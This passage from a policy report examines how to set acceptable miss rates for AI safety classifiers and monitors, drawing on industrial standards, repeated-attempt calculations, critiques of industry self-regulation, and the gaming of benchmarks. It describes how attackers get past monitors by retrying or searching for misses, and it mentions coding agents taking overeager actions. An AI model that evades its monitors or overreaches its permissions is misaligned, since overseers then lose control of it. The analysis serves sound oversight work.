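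The table can't show which guardrail is best. The 8.5% is the share of requests that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse, while the 3% is the share that got past a filter, and Grok might still have refused some of those. The cases are also too different to compare, ranging from requests for help with weapons to an agent's overeager actions.

A classifier's miss rate also depends on its threshold, so readers need the false-alarm rate to see the trade-off. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate with a 0.4% false-alarm rate in March, but gave no false-alarm rate with its August figure.

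OpenAI acknowledged that its o3 test didn't account for people who try again after the monitor blocks them. If an attacker has a 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor on each try, the chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries is about 48%. A regulator who set a 2% limit would therefore have to specify whether it applied to a single request or to all of an attacker's tries combined.

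### Failure limits in industrial safety

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns and similar protection do use numerical limits. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels by the probability that a protective function fails when something dangerous happens:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Most it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 time in 10 |
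| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 time in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 time in 10,000 |

The level the standard requires varies by machine. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate an explosion once every 10,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in every 1,000 emergencies, which calls for level 3. AI companies can derive a miss rate from a tolerable level of risk in the same way, but they usually know far less about how often people will try to build weapons than engineers know about how often pressure rises.

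Judged only by these limits, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex would reach level 1, with 9.7% of overeager actions missed, while auto mode, at 17% and 11%, would not. This comparison is too generous, because the limits are for protection that is needed at most once a year. For protection needed more often, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. If the invented chat service received its 100 harmful exchanges over a year, its five misses would average about one every 1,750 hours, which is about 57 times the level 1 limit.

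### Why the industrial limits assume no opponent

Part of the calculation behind these levels depends on equipment breaking at random. Suppose that a safety valve gets stuck about once in a million hours, and that engineers test it once a year, or every T = 8,760 hours. If λ is the hourly rate at which it gets stuck, the average chance that it is already stuck when an emergency comes is about

λ × T / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.44%

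which is within level 2. This works because the emergency has nothing to do with the state of the valve. If someone could find out when the valve was stuck and raise the pressure at that moment, the chance of failure would be 100%, even though the valve was no less reliable. An attacker who searches for a classifier's misses does much the same.

Ordinary software doesn't wear out as hardware does, so IEC 61508 aims to reduce design mistakes by recommending stricter development and testing methods at higher safety integrity levels. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that developers build AI systems using very different methods from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so they need other arguments for safety. Engineers haven't yet agreed on what counts as good practice. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where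 the consequences could be severe and there is a lot of uncertainty.

Industrial engineers usually treat sabotage under separate security standards. One such standard, IEC 62443, defines its levels by the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker a system should withstand, rather than by a probability of failure. This is closer to how the EU code describes model thieves and how AISI measures jailbreaks by the hours its experts need. The IEC 61508 approach, which uses a probability of failure, fits accidental mistakes by a coding agent better, because nobody is choosing when the classifier fails.

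### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the public's role in deciding which risks are acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

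Khlaaf and West argue that governments never had this debate about AI, and that companies instead set looser limits, which they justified by the need to stay ahead of China and by speculative risks of human extinction. They also accuse the AI industry of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering while weakening their meaning.

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. That would count against Anthropic's main argument for auto mode, that its classifier stops far more dangerous commands than tired users do. But Khlaaf and West write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, where a failure can kill people. Their objection is weaker for a developer's test database, because the developer can restore it and bears most of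 the harm from a mistake.

Public limits on risk wouldn't directly determine an acceptable miss rate either. A limit like Starr's applies to each person's chance of dying and would do little to prevent rare disasters. An attack that killed 1,000 people once a decade in a country of 340 million would add only about 0.3 deaths a year per million people, far below a limit of 100. Governments would also need a limit on disasters that kill many people at once, and someone would still have to estimate how many attackers there are and how much harm each could do.

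### The case against a fixed number

A company could meet a maximum miss rate by blocking more harmless requests. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting false alarms, but companies could still test against easier attacks. Llama Guard 3, for example, would meet a 20% maximum miss rate on the hand-picked actions described earlier but far exceed it on AgentDojo. If the regulator published a standard test, companies could train on it. Training of this kind probably helps explain why PIGuard did so well on one benchmark and so badly on another.

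A fixed number could also become outdated within months. Meta SecAlign's attack success rate stayed low only until researchers adapted their attacks to it. A miss rate that is acceptable for one model may be far too high for the next if the new model can help an attacker much more.

The EU code by Samwald and colleagues describes AI safety as an evolving field and encourages companies to find more efficient ways to get equal or better results. Companies also have to reassess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if their safeguards become materially less effective.

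Volkswagen gamed US emissions tests in this way. Its diesel cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory because their software detected the test, but they emitted far more on the road. After the fraud came to light in 2015, regulators kept the numerical limits but made the tests harder to predict, and the EU began requiring tests on real roads. An AI regulator could similarly keep its attacks secret and change them often. That would address much of the worry about gaming, but the regulator would need skilled attackers of its own and would have to decide how long they should spend attacking each system.

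### Who has to prove it

Even when the limit is agreed, whether a guardrail passes can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is a 1% miss rate and a guardrail has stopped all 100 attacks in a test. If officials have to prove that the guardrail is inadequate, they have no evidence, and the company can release the model. If the company has to prove that it is adequate, the guardrail needs to stop about 300 attacks without a miss.

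The EU code requires the company to justify its decision and allow a safety margin, but the company is the first to judge whether it has done so. SB 53 requires companies to publish their reasoning, but they don't have to convince anyone before releasing a model. Under the White House accord, an auditor can tell a company's board that the controls don't work, and the board committee is then supposed to make sure the company fixes them.
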